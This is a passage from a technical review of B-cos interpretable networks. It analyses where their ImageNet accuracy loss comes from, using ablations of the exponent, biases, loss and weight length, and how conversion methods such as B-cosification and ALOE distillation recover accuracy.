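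Alignment pressure might also reduce overfitting, since it limits what the weights can do. That would explain why B-cos transformers catch up where standard ones stop improving, and why they do so well on top-5 accuracy. It would help when training on few images with a light training recipe. But stronger augmentation and more data also reduce overfitting, so the benefit would shrink where those are available.

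The CNN results give little evidence that making a B-cos network larger eliminates its accuracy loss. The B-cos ResNet-152 loses more accuracy than the B-cos ResNet-50, and the B-cos ConvNeXt-Base, which is about as large as the Base transformer, loses 4.4 points. Neither result is conclusive for transformers, because the two ResNets differ in depth rather than width and the ConvNeXt recipe may not suit B-cos networks.

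The evidence suggests that B-cos makes tiny transformers much less accurate, and that the loss is smaller for larger ones when B-cos and standard models are both trained briefly with light augmentation. It doesn't show that the loss disappears, because B-cos models come close only to baselines that are well below the accuracy standard transformers can reach.

Training both versions of the Base model for 300 epochs, with strong augmentation and equal tuning, would separate the two explanations. If larger models can meet the B-cos constraint without losing accuracy, the B-cos version should rise to around 82% along with the standard one. If the accuracy loss only looked small because the baselines were weak, the standard model should lead by several points. Böhle and colleagues released weights for three CNNs trained with the long recipe, but for no transformer trained that way. Ninety epochs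 from random weights may be too few for these models, since a pretrained Small transformer converted by the method in *B-cosification* matched the accuracy of the B-cos one trained from scratch, and did so nine times faster.

Standard transformers have continued to improve. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a Large model trained only on ImageNet, 8.2 points above the best B-cos transformer trained from scratch. Some of that lead comes from using larger images, 384 pixels on a side instead of 224. Among B-cos networks, a CNN is still the better choice for accuracy. The ResNet-50 trained for 600 epochs reaches 79.5%, 1.7 points more than the Large transformer with a stem, and has less than a sixth of the parameters.

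## Where does the lost accuracy come from?

B-cos networks differ from standard ones in several ways that could lower accuracy: the exponent B, the missing biases and activation functions, the loss function, the unit-length weights and the training recipe. Nobody appears to have published an ImageNet experiment that separates the effects of all of these. The partial evidence suggests that the exponent and the unit-length weights reduce accuracy only slightly, and that changing the training recipe can change accuracy by as much as the average loss of 1.1 p.p. The evidence on biases and activation functions conflicts.

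### The exponent on CIFAR-10

The experiment that comes closest to measuring the accuracy lost to alignment used small images. Böhle and colleagues trained the same nine-layer CNN on CIFAR-10 with seven values of B. The network had no skip connections or normalisation, but it used MaxOut, so it could model non-linear relationships even at B = 1.

| B | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
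| Accuracy | 93.5% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 92.4% |

The localisation score rose with B throughout, but accuracy peaked at B = 1.25 and had fallen by 1.4 p.p. at B = 2.5. At B = 2, the value used on ImageNet, accuracy was 0.3 p.p. lower than at B = 1 and 0.6 p.p. below its peak. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.25 p.p., so chance could explain the 0.3 p.p. difference, but probably not the whole 1.4 p.p. fall.

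Böhle and colleagues changed two other settings along with B. Outputs shrink as B grows, so they multiplied each layer's output by a constant that rose from about 71 to 100 over the sweep. They also divided the final output by a temperature that fell from about 800 million to 18,000. The largest change in temperature, by a factor of about 90, came between B = 1.75 and B = 2, where accuracy also first dropped noticeably. Changing only the temperature shifted a CoDA-Net's accuracy by 0.4 p.p. on the same dataset, so the sweep doesn't completely isolate the effect of B.

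### The exponent on ImageNet

*B-cosification* contains a similar sweep on ImageNet, but its networks started from the trained weights of standard networks, kept their ReLUs, dropped their biases and then trained for another 90 epochs. The table gives the accuracy for each B, with the localisation score in brackets.

| Network | B = 1 | B = 1.25 | B = 1.5 | B = 1.75 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
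| ResNet-18 | 70.7% (34) | 71.5% (68) | 71.6% (84) | 71.6% (87) | 71.5% (87) |
| ResNet-50 | 76.5% (46) | 76.8% (86) | 76.8% (91) | 76.4% (92) | 76.6% (92) |
| ResNet-50, stronger starting weights | 77.7% (46) | 77.5% (87) | 77.6% (91) | 77.5% (92) | 77.3% (92) |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.8% (30) | 76.3% (77) | 76.4% (87) | 76.6% (90) | 76.4% (91) |

Going from B = 1 to B = 2 raised accuracy in three of the four cases and lowered it by 0.4 p.p. in the other. These are single runs, but they show no consistent loss of accuracy. Most of the gain in localisation occurred by B = 1.5, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also no lower than at B = 1.

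However, these networks had the advantage of starting from trained weights. Their results show that a CNN with B = 2 can be as accurate as one with B = 1, but not that training from random weights would find such a solution as easily.

Raising B further may not improve alignment everywhere. *B-cos LM* (2025), which applies the method to language models, measured the cosine between weights and inputs in every B-cos layer of BERT on 100 examples. Alignment was higher at B = 1.5 than at B = 1. At B = 2.5, the best-aligned weight-input pairs were even more closely aligned, but some pairs were very poorly aligned. The paper suggests that some weights had specialised in particular inputs and matched others badly. In image classifiers, such specialisation would hurt small networks most, since they have few units to spare.

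### Activation functions

On CIFAR-10, the nine-layer network with B = 2 reached 93.2% accuracy with MaxOut and 91.5% without it. This drop of 1.7 percentage points is larger than the effect of any change in B. But MaxOut also doubles the number of weights, so some of the drop may come from the smaller size of the network without it.

In the 2022 DenseNet-121 runs, MaxOut raised the B-cos network's ImageNet accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Only 0.6 of those points came from MaxOut itself, and the other 1.1 came from the extra parameters.

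Most of the newer B-cos CNNs have no activation function. When *B-cosification* removed the ReLUs from a converted ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.4%, by far the largest effect of any component it tested. However, a B-cos ResNet-18 trained from random weights without ReLUs reaches 68.7%, so most of the drop (5.3 p.p.) evidently occurred because the converted network's starting weights came from a network with ReLUs. The missing ReLUs could account for the remaining 2.8 p.p., but the converted network with ReLUs also benefited from its earlier training.

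Another result from *B-cosification*, however, makes it harder to blame the lost accuracy on the absence of ReLUs. A ResNet-50 with B = 2 and ReLUs reached only 72.7% from random weights, compared with 75.9% for the original B-cos ResNet-50, which has no ReLUs. The network with ReLUs used a training recipe meant for fine-tuning, so this doesn't show that ReLUs lower accuracy.

### The bias-free control

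Böhle and colleagues' main evidence about the source of the loss comes from standard ImageNet CNNs that they trained without biases, to allow a fair comparison with B-cos CNNs, which also have none. The B-cos networks scored between 0.6 percentage points below and 6.2 percentage points above these controls, and Böhle and colleagues conclude that the difference vanishes.

They report only the differences, but subtracting each one from the B-cos accuracy gives the accuracy of the control:

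| Network | Control without biases | Control against published baseline | B-cos against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.6% | −0.8 p.p. | −0.6 p.p. |
| ResNet-18 | 68.4% | −1.4 p.p. | +0.3 p.p. |
| ResNet-34 | 72.2% | −1.1 p.p. | −0.1 p.p. |
| ResNet-50 | 73.5% | −2.6 p.p. | +2.4 p.p. |
| ResNet-101 | 70.1% | −7.3 p.p. | +6.2 p.p. |
| ResNet-152 | 73.4% | −4.9 p.p. | +3.2 p.p. |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.4% | −1.0 p.p. | +0.2 p.p. |
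| DenseNet-161 | 71.4% | −5.7 p.p. | +5.2 p.p. |
| DenseNet-169 | 74.7% | −0.9 p.p. | +0.3 p.p. |
| DenseNet-201 | 75.3% | −1.6 p.p. | +0.3 p.p. |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.0% | −2.6 p.p. | +0.6 p.p. |

Some of these controls look less accurate than they should be. ResNet-101 is 2.1 p.p. less accurate than ResNet-34, which has a third as many layers. DenseNet-161 is 2.0 p.p. less accurate than the much smaller DenseNet-121, and ResNet-152 is no better than ResNet-50. If biases mattered this much to deep networks, DenseNet-201 should have lost a lot of accuracy too, but it lost only 1.6 p.p. More likely, a few controls trained badly, perhaps because the learning rate did not suit them. The largest B-cos leads are therefore over poor baselines.

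Without ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, the B-cos networks are on average 0.4 p.p. more accurate than the controls, and the controls are 1.5 p.p. less accurate than the published baselines. This still suggests that bias-free CNNs trained for about 90 epochs are no less accurate with B-cos units than with ordinary ones.

The missing biases may not be the cause of the lost accuracy, because the published baselines come from torchvision's own training runs and the controls may differ from them in more than their biases. If Böhle and colleagues had trained a standard CNN with biases themselves, the comparison would have shown how much of the 1.5 p.p. is due to training. The control also leaves out ConvNeXts and transformers, which lose the most accuracy.

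### Do classifiers need biases?

Other experiments, including the one by Hesse and colleagues, suggest that biases contribute little to accuracy. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) reports that image classifiers train almost identically with and without biases. It also proves that a network without biases makes the same prediction at any contrast. If every pixel value doubles, each ReLU passes or blocks the same signals as before and every class score doubles, so the ranking of the classes stays the same. This restriction is fairly harmless for photographs, because a darker picture of a dog still shows a dog.

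Removing a network's biases after training is sometimes more damaging. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) set the biases to zero in trained ImageNet networks and found that all the networks sensitive to this change used batch normalisation. But the networks were not retrained to adapt to the change.

*B-cosification* gave its networks that chance. It trained converted networks at B = 2 both with and without biases:

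| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Localisation with biases | Localisation without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.3% | 71.5% | 46.8 | 87.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 76.6% | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| ResNet-50, stronger starting weights | 77.2% | 77.3% | 88.5 | 91.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 76.3% | 76.4% | 86.9 | 91.2 |

Removing the biases did not lower accuracy in any of the four. B-cos CNNs also avoid subtracting the stored average in batch normalisation. When *B-cosification* put this subtraction back into a ResNet-18, accuracy fell by 0.5 p.p. and the localisation score fell from 86.8 to 28.8.

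Biases can matter a lot for the explanations. In Böhle and colleagues' small ResNets with batch normalisation, they supplied most of the score difference between the top two classes. This is compatible with their small effect on accuracy, because a network without biases can use the image input in their place.

The B-cos ResNet-18 that relied on image edges had done that. The colour encoding is another possible source of a constant. The values r and 1 − r always add to 1, so an ordinary linear filter with equal weights on both gives the same output for every colour. A B-cos unit comes close to this, since with B = 2 and equal weights on all six channels of one pixel, its output is always between 0.87 and 1.22. Such substitutes keep the contribution map complete but can make it harder to read.

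### The loss function and its targets

B-cos networks use binary cross-entropy instead of the usual softmax loss. On ImageNet, the newer ones use a target of 1/1,000 for wrong classes, which keeps them from relying on image edges.

The earlier target of 0 encouraged evidence against the wrong classes, and the size of the training signal shows how strongly. When all scores are zero, the correct class gets an upward push of 0.999, the difference between its target and its probability. With a target of 0, each of the 999 wrong classes gets a downward push of only 0.001, but together these pushes equal the upward one. The new target removes them.

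This could lower accuracy, because evidence against a class is often useful. A visible beak, for example, counts against every breed of dog. Böhle and colleagues show how the new targets changed the contribution maps, but they don't report accuracy with both kinds of target, so the effect is unknown.

B-cos networks add a constant of −6.9 to each score, a related part of the loss function whose effect has been measured once. Removing it from a converted ResNet-18 lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.8% and raised the localisation score from 86.8 to 92.6, so the constant seems to improve accuracy but reduce localisation. The 0.7 p.p. change comes from a single run, but it is more than half the average accuracy loss of B-cos CNNs. Details of the loss function could matter as much as the B-cos units themselves.

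### Unit-length weights

The fixed length of B-cos weights hardly matters in a CNN with batch normalisation, which divides a filter's outputs by their standard deviation. If a filter produces the values 2, 4 and 6, making its weights three times as long changes these to 6, 12 and 18, but the standard deviation also triples, so the normalised values stay the same. The restriction therefore does not limit what a layer followed by batch normalisation can compute. *B-cosification* makes this argument and leaves the weights unrestricted, although not every layer in every network is followed by normalisation.

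Transformers provide a direct test. *B-cosification* converted six of them with and without unit-length weights and averaged three runs of each:

| Transformer | Unrestricted weights | Unit-length weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 69.3% | 68.5% | −0.8 p.p. |
| Small | 75.2% | 76.0% | +0.8 p.p. |
| Base | 75.3% | 76.9% | +1.6 p.p. |
| Tiny, with stem | 72.3% | 73.2% | +0.9 p.p. |
| Small, with stem | 76.0% | 78.0% | +2.0 p.p. |
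| Base, with stem | 76.7% | 78.3% | +1.6 p.p. |

Unit-length weights improved accuracy in five of the six models, and by 1.0 p.p. on average across all six. Only the plain Tiny model did worse. It lost 0.8 p.p., which is far too little to explain the 10.3 p.p. lost by the B-cos version trained from scratch. The gains in the larger models fit the idea that limiting the weights reduces overfitting.

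### The training recipe

We can see how much depends on training by comparing networks that shared at least part of their training. *B-cosification* took pretrained standard and B-cos networks and trained both for another 90 epochs with the same procedure.

| Network | B-cos against standard, before | Standard, after | B-cos, after | Difference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −1.1 p.p. | 71.0% | 68.9% | −2.1 p.p. |
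| ResNet-50 | −0.2 p.p. | 76.8% | 75.6% | −1.2 p.p. |
| DenseNet-121 | −0.8 p.p. | 76.1% | 73.8% | −2.3 p.p. |
| Tiny transformer | −10.3 p.p. | 72.1% | 63.7% | −8.4 p.p. |
| Small transformer | −5.2 p.p. | 76.4% | 72.5% | −3.9 p.p. |
| Base transformer | −0.9 p.p. | 75.8% | 75.3% | −0.5 p.p. |

The gap widened for all three CNNs and narrowed for the transformers. The Tiny and Small B-cos transformers gained more than 3 p.p. each, so part of their original loss was due to short training. The B-cos ResNet-50 did not improve in this second round of training, but the 600-epoch recipe takes it to 79.5%, so it still had room to improve. The wider gaps for CNNs may therefore reflect the training procedure as much as the architecture.

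In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) trained B-cos and standard networks from random weights for 90 epochs on ImageNet, with the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and image augmentation, and one seed. The B-cos ResNet-50 was 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the standard one (72.2% against 70.4%), while the B-cos DenseNet-121 was 1.0 percentage point less accurate (66.8% against 67.8%).

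These results don't show that B-cos improves a ResNet-50, because all four networks are well below their usual accuracy. The standard ResNet-50 is 5.7 p.p. below torchvision's figure, and the B-cos version is 3.7 p.p. below Böhle and colleagues' figure. Arya and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower than Böhle and colleagues did. They also used no weight decay, which many recipes for standard networks rely on but B-cos networks with unit-length weights don't need. The two kinds of network also had different loss functions. Even identical settings can favour one kind of network, and here the change of recipe shifted the ResNet-50 comparison by 2.0 p.p., nearly twice the average accuracy loss of B-cos CNNs.

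### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive experiment would train networks on ImageNet from random weights and change one component at a time. *B-cosification* changes single components but starts from trained weights, and Arya and colleagues change all the components together when they train from random weights.

The changes would have to include both adding B-cos components to a standard ResNet-50 and restoring standard components in a B-cos one, because the effect of each component depends on the others. On CIFAR-100, for example, removing ReLU lowered an ordinary CNN's accuracy by 32 percentage points but did not lower it in the version equivalent to B = 2.

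The five components (the exponent, biases, activation functions, loss and weight length) give 12 networks: the two complete designs and five variants of each. Two of the variants would have B = 1 and no activation function, which makes them almost linear and therefore useless as classifiers, so ten networks remain. Any variant with MaxOut would need narrower layers to keep the number of parameters equal.

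Each of the ten would need its own learning rate, chosen from the same number of trials on images held back from the training set. Five trials and three final runs with different seeds for each would make 80 training runs in total. If accuracy varies between seeds as much as it does for standard ResNets, this variation would give the difference between two averages a standard error of about 0.08 p.p., small enough to detect an effect of 0.2 p.p. The same test on a Tiny transformer would be at least as informative, since the accuracy loss there is much larger. The amount of compute would be considerable but not unusual, since *ResNet strikes back* trained a single ResNet-50 design 100 times just to study the effect of the seed.

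## Does starting from a pretrained model remove the cost?

Starting from a trained network removes most of the accuracy loss relative to that network. *B-cosification* converted twelve standard networks to B-cos networks. Five became more accurate, and only one lost more than about 1 percentage point. *Align Once to Explain* (Maser, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) introduced a later method, ALOE, and applied it to much stronger vision transformers. All the B-cos versions except the smallest stayed within 0.6 points of the originals. But both methods require training an ordinary network first. Their results show that accurate B-cos networks exist, but not that training from random weights would find them.

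### Rewriting a standard network as a B-cos network

B-cosification first modifies the network without changing its output. If B is 1 and the weights can have any length, a B-cos unit computes an ordinary dot product, so a standard network is already a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases, except for its input and activation functions.

B-cos networks take six colour channels, but a pretrained first layer has weights for only three. The conversion relies on standard normalisation, which subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. After this step, a channel and its inverse always have the same size and opposite signs. For example, if the red channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a red value of 0.7 normalises to 1. The inverted channel, 1 − r, has the same mean and standard deviation, so its value of 0.3 normalises to −1. The conversion therefore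 gives half of each pretrained weight to the original channel and the other half, with its sign reversed, to the inverted one. A weight of 0.8 becomes 0.4 and −0.4, and the result is still 0.4 × 1 + (−0.4) × (−1) = 0.8.

The original B-cos networks don't use this preprocessing. As a side effect of keeping it, a pixel of exactly average colour becomes six zeros and cannot contribute to the class score, just as a black pixel cannot in a network with three unnormalised channels.

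The activation functions can stay. ReLU is a special case of MaxOut in which the second unit's weights are all zero, so it keeps the network dynamic-linear. Transformers use GELU, a smoother function that multiplies each value by a factor between 0 and 1, such as 0.84 for an input of 1 and 0.16 for an input of −1. These factors are fixed for a given image, so they become part of W(x), as the B-cos scaling factors do.

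| | Standard network | B-cos from scratch | After B-cosification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour channels | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Normalised input | Yes | No | Yes |
| Length of weights | Any | 1 | Any |
| Activation function | ReLU | None in most models | ReLU |
| Biases | Yes | No | No |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Only the changes in the last two rows alter what a standard network computes. Before those changes, W(x) can be drawn in colour but is no easier to read.

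### Raising B and removing the biases

Changing B from 1 to 2 disrupts a trained network. A unit whose weights and input have a cosine similarity of 0.1 now produces a tenth of its former output. The later layers were not trained on such values, so the network needs further training.

*B-cosification* tested whether gradual changes would reduce a ResNet-18's accuracy less than immediate ones, and found little difference. Setting B to 2 at once gave 71.5%, and raising it over the first 5 of 90 epochs gave 71.6%. Spreading the increase over all 90 epochs gave only 70.2%, perhaps because the network then had almost no time to train at its final B. Letting the network learn the values of B gave 71.8%. Shrinking the biases gradually gave between 71.2% and 71.6%, compared with 71.5% for removing them immediately.

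The final method is therefore the simplest one, which sets B to 2, deletes every bias and trains on ImageNet for another 90 epochs. After the first epoch, pictures of W(x) already resemble those of a B-cos network trained from scratch.

### Accuracy after conversion

The table compares the converted networks with their originals and with B-cos networks trained from scratch. It also shows the originals' accuracy after the same 90 extra epochs of training without the conversion. The last column gives the epoch at which the converted network matched the accuracy of the B-cos network trained from scratch.

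| Network | Original | Original, trained further | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Epoch of catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 71.0% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 29 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 46 |
| ResNet-50, stronger weights | 80.9% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 76.1% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 18 |
| Tiny transformer | 70.3% | 72.1% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 10 |
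| Small | 74.4% | 76.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 10 |
| Base | 75.3% | 75.8% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 57 |
| Large | 75.8% | 75.7% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 66 |
| Tiny, with stem | 72.6% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 72.3% | 10 |
| Small, with stem | 75.7% | 76.9% | 74.5% | 76.0% | 32 |
| Base, with stem | 76.8% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 76.7% | Never |
| Large, with stem | 77.9% | 77.6% | 77.8% | 77.1% | Never |

On average, the converted networks are 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch. The plain Tiny transformer gains the most, with its accuracy gap to the original model shrinking from 10.3 points to 1.0. A shortage of units therefore cannot explain most of the gap seen when training from scratch, at least in a network that keeps GELU.

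Part of the improvement comes from the extra training, which also helps standard networks. When the originals are trained for the same number of additional epochs, the four converted CNNs match them on average, and the eight converted transformers average 1.1 points less accurate. The two Tiny models are 2.8 and 2.5 points less accurate. Under this procedure, conversion therefore doesn't seem to reduce accuracy for CNNs, but it still does for small transformers.

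The ResNet-50 with stronger weights is the exception to the good results. Its weights came from PyTorch's 600-epoch recipe, and conversion lowered its accuracy from 80.9% to 77.3%. The standard network fell almost as far, to 77.7%, when fine-tuned the same way, so about 3.2 of the 3.6 lost points come from the fine-tuning procedure, which only crops and mirrors the images. The B-cos ResNet-50 that Böhle and colleagues trained from scratch for 600 epochs is more accurate than the converted one, at 79.5%. A conversion that kept the heavier image augmentation might lose less accuracy, but *B-cosification* doesn't include one.

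The time saved also depends on what the converted network is compared with. A converted Small transformer needs 10 epochs to match the accuracy that a B-cos version trained from scratch reaches in 90, which the paper counts as a ninefold speedup. The average speedup is 5.2 among the ten networks that catch up. These figures leave out the original network's training, which was necessary even though someone who downloads the weights does not have to repeat it. The Small transformer's speedup also falls from 9.0 to 2.7 if the from-scratch version trains for another 90 epochs.

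### Converting CLIP

Retraining on ImageNet labels suits a network that only has to classify ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP model has a wider use. It turns images and texts into vectors, and training on captioned images makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. CLIP can then classify images without training on that set of classes, which is called zero-shot classification. It predicts the class whose description, such as "a photo of a horse", has the vector closest to the image's.

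*B-cosification* converted a CLIP model based on ResNet-50 and trained it, without labels, to reproduce the original's image vectors. The converted model reached 59% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet when trained on ImageNet's training images, and 52% when trained on the 3 million web images in CC3M. The original model reached 60%.

The first result would look worse on unfamiliar images. Across a range of natural photograph datasets, the ImageNet-trained version averaged 47.2% and the original 51.5%. On specialised images, such as satellite and medical pictures, the ImageNet-trained version averaged 34.3%, the CC3M version 39.0% and the original 45.2%. A converted model evidently matches the original best on the kind of image it was trained with.

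### How ALOE copies a teacher's features

ALOE ("align once to explain") extends this copying to the inside of the network. It is meant for foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of images and then used as a starting point for many tasks. Maser and colleagues used three kinds: a supervised ViT, trained on labelled images; SigLIP2, trained on about 10 billion images with texts; and DINOv3, trained on images alone.

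The original network is the teacher, and its weights stay frozen. The student is a B-cos version with the same width and depth, which starts from the converted weights of the teacher. The two process the same unlabelled image, and training changes the student until its features match the teacher's. For each comparison, the loss is

1 − cos(student's features, teacher's features).

If the teacher's features are (3, 4), a student with features (6, 8) has a loss of 0, because only the direction matters. A student with features (5, 0) matches the teacher's magnitude, but their cosine is 0.6, so the loss is 0.4. Maser and colleagues chose the cosine because feature magnitudes vary widely between teachers.

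One part of the loss compares the student's final vector for the whole image with the teacher's. Another compares their vectors for individual patches at one third, two thirds and the full depth of the network. A third keeps the overall size of each layer's weights close to the teacher's, since the weights could otherwise grow without limit in long training runs. Once the student matches the teacher, it can replace the teacher in other tasks without further conversion.

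The comparisons inside the network were essential. In a test with SigLIP2, matching only the final image vector gave an average accuracy of 75.5% over several datasets. Adding the vectors at full depth raised this to 77.9%, and adding those at two thirds of the depth raised it to 85.2%. The comparison at one third added only 0.2 points, and matching every block was slightly worse than matching three. A B-cos student apparently has trouble learning to reproduce the teacher's final output from that output alone.

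The released models don't quite follow this description. According to Hugging Face's *ALOE*, the page for their weights, the comparisons were made one block too early, so the 12-block Base model was compared with its teacher after blocks 3, 7 and 11 instead of 4, 8 and 12. Hugging Face's *ALOEv2 (multi-resolution DINOv3)* describes a corrected version with further training at several image sizes. Its Base model reaches 83.92% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as before, so the mistake hardly affected ImageNet accuracy.

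### ALOE's accuracy on ImageNet

To test the features, Maser and colleagues freeze the network and train a single linear layer on top of it with ImageNet's labels. The accuracy of this linear probe shows how easily the classes can be told apart from the features. The paper and its appendix both give results for Base transformers, and the numbers differ:

| Teacher | Reported in | Teacher's accuracy | ALOE | Difference | Plain B-cosification |
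|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Main text | 80.74% | 81.00% | +0.26 p.p. | 71.76% |
| | Appendix | 81.16% | 81.12% | −0.04 p.p. | 77.65% |
| SigLIP2 | Main text | 84.24% | 83.67% | −0.57 p.p. | 75.84% |
| | Appendix | 84.20% | 83.80% | −0.40 p.p. | 75.05% |
| DINOv3 | Main text | 84.34% | 83.75% | −0.59 p.p. | 78.86% |
| | Appendix | 84.36% | 84.04% | −0.32 p.p. | 73.64% |

The released Base models score slightly higher again, with 83.87% for SigLIP2 and 84.14% for DINOv3. These differences matter little for ALOE, which is within 0.6 points of the teacher in every version. They matter a lot for plain B-cosification, whose accuracy changes by 5.9 points for the supervised ViT and 5.2 for DINOv3. For the supervised ViT, ALOE's advantage over plain B-cosification is 9.2 points in the main text and abstract, but only 3.5 in the appendix.

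Plain B-cosification may also do poorly on the supervised ViT and DINOv3 because it retrains these strong networks on ImageNet labels. The strong ResNet-50 lost over 3 points from such retraining even as a standard network. Retraining the standard teachers with the same procedure would show how much of the gap comes from retraining. ALOE may also benefit from a convolutional stem, which Maser and colleagues list among the conversion steps in their slides. A stem added 2.7 points to the Base B-cos transformer trained from scratch, but the paper reports no version of ALOE without one.

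With larger models, the losses become very small:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | ALOE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Small | 78.64% | 77.72% | −0.92 p.p. |
| DINOv3 Large | 86.92% | 86.64% | −0.28 p.p. |
| SigLIP2 Large | 87.20% | 87.08% | −0.12 p.p. |
| SigLIP2 with 400 million parameters | 87.89% | 87.76% | −0.13 p.p. |
| The same with larger images | 88.62% | 88.36% | −0.26 p.p. |

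Chance could explain these differences for every model except the Small one. The accuracy loss shrinks with model size for DINOv3, as it did for B-cos transformers trained from scratch, but this time the baselines are strong.

A linear probe could in principle hide damage to the features, because its training can make up for some distortion, whereas zero-shot classification involves no such training. When Maser and colleagues paired the student with SigLIP2's original text model, the Base version reached 77.20% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.07% for the teacher and 61.01% for plain B-cosification. The Large version reached 81.97%, compared with 82.28% for its teacher. Both losses relative to the teacher are somewhat larger than with a probe but still below 1 point.

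### How much data the copying needs

ALOE's main results use YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million web images. To see whether fewer would do, Maser and colleagues trained SigLIP2 Base students on parts of it:

| Images for alignment | Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 15,000 | 82.81% |
| 150,000 | 83.33% |
| 1.5 million | 83.46% |
| 15 million | 83.80% |

Using only a thousandth of the images lowers accuracy by just 1 point, and the results for DINOv3 change similarly little. One reason is that the teacher gives the student far more information about each image than an ImageNet label would. A label picks one of 1,000 classes, while the teacher supplies 768 numbers for each of 196 patches at three depths, or about 450,000 numbers per image.

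Maser and colleagues describe ALOE as 100 to 1,000 times more data-efficient than training from scratch, since SigLIP2 needed about 10 billion images. But the student starts from weights that already contain what the teacher learnt from those images, and the probe then uses ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled images. The 15,000 images are the additional data for making an existing model interpretable, so they are weak evidence of how much data a B-cos network would need without the teacher.

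### Representing a solution and learning it

A network can represent a solution if some setting of its weights produces it, but training may not find that setting. Ba and Caruana (2013) demonstrated this in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, where they trained a network with a single hidden layer of 400,000 non-linear units to recognise speech sounds. When trained on the correct labels, it got 23.6% of the sounds wrong. They then trained the same architecture on the same recordings to copy the scores of nine deep CNNs, and its error rate fell to 20.0%, close to the 19.5% of a single deep CNN. The shallow network could therefore represent the better solution, but training on the correct labels had not found it.

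ALOE provides the same kind of evidence for B-cos. The most accurate B-cos network trained from scratch on ImageNet reaches 80.2%, while ALOE's students reach up to 88.4% with a probe. A large transformer can therefore use units with B = 2 and no biases and still be about as accurate as the best standard transformers of its kind. Any remaining gap isn't necessarily a limit of the architecture. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that students often fail to match their teachers even when they have the capacity to, largely because the optimisation is difficult.

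ALOE's results cannot establish how much of the from-scratch loss comes from learning. The abstract of *Align Once to Explain* reports that its Base model beats a fully supervised B-cos transformer by 6.6 points, which matches the difference between 81.0% and the 74.4% from Böhle and colleagues. In Ba and Caruana's experiment, teacher and student used the same recordings, so only the training signal differed. But ALOE's DINOv3 teacher learnt from about 1,000 times as many images as are in ImageNet's training set, and its SigLIP2 teacher from more than 7,000 times as many. More data can also raise the accuracy of standard transformers.

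The conversions in *B-cosification* allow a cleaner comparison, because the transformers were trained only on ImageNet. A B-cos Tiny transformer trained from random weights for 180 epochs reached 63.7%, while one trained as a standard network for the first 90 of those epochs and then converted reached 69.3%. For Small, the accuracies were 72.5% and 75.2%, and for Base both were 75.3%. The Tiny and Small B-cos transformers thus seem to have trouble learning solutions that they can represent, while the Base model doesn't. The comparison isn't perfect, because the converted networks also differ in their activation functions and weight lengths. But unit-length weights alone don't explain the result, since a converted Tiny model with such weights still reached 68.5%.

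In practice, the distinction matters most when no suitable teacher is available, as with a new type of data or a new architecture. The developer then has to train an opaque network first or accept the result of training from scratch. Even when a teacher is available, the student's contribution maps explain the student's scores, not the teacher's. Two networks with accuracies near 84% could disagree on almost a third of the images if they made their mistakes on different ones.

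### Is the alignment weaker in converted networks?

An accurate B-cos network is of interest only if its weights still align with its inputs, and the converted networks drop some of the features meant to ensure this. One is the limit on a unit's output. *B-cos GNNs* notes that this limit, ‖x‖, holds only if the weights have length 1. Without that restriction, lengthening the weights from (1, 0) to (10, 0) raises the output for the input (3, 4) from 1.8 to 18 at B = 2, without improving alignment.

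In CNNs, batch normalisation cancels the effect of weight length wherever it follows a layer, so little changes. In transformers, a layer's output is added to the skip connection before the next normalisation, so longer weights give that layer a larger share of the sum. The network can therefore use longer weights to make a poorly aligned unit contribute more.

ALOE removes another source of alignment pressure. Böhle and colleagues derive alignment from the B-cos transformation together with the binary cross-entropy loss, which rewards large scores for the correct class. ALOE's cosine loss doesn't depend on the size of the student's features, so once they point in the right direction, better-aligned weights don't reduce the loss. Maser and colleagues still attribute their readable explanations to alignment pressure, but their experiments all use B = 2, so they don't show what the exponent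 contributes.

The measurements are more reassuring than the theory. Converted CNNs have localisation scores within 2 points of those of B-cos networks trained from scratch. Their scores were far lower at B = 1, which suggests that the exponent is mainly responsible for the good localisation, even when the weights can have any length. ALOE's maps also localise objects far better than post-hoc maps of its teachers.

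Localisation is an indirect test, though, because a map can highlight the right object even if the network's weights match their inputs poorly. Neither paper reports the cosines between weights and inputs, which *B-cos LM* measured for language models. Anyone could compute them from the released weights by running the same images through a B-cos transformer trained from scratch, a converted one and an ALOE student. Training a second ALOE student with B = 1 would show whether its readable explanations come from the exponent or from the features it copied.

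## What does the lost accuracy buy, and are the explanations faithful?

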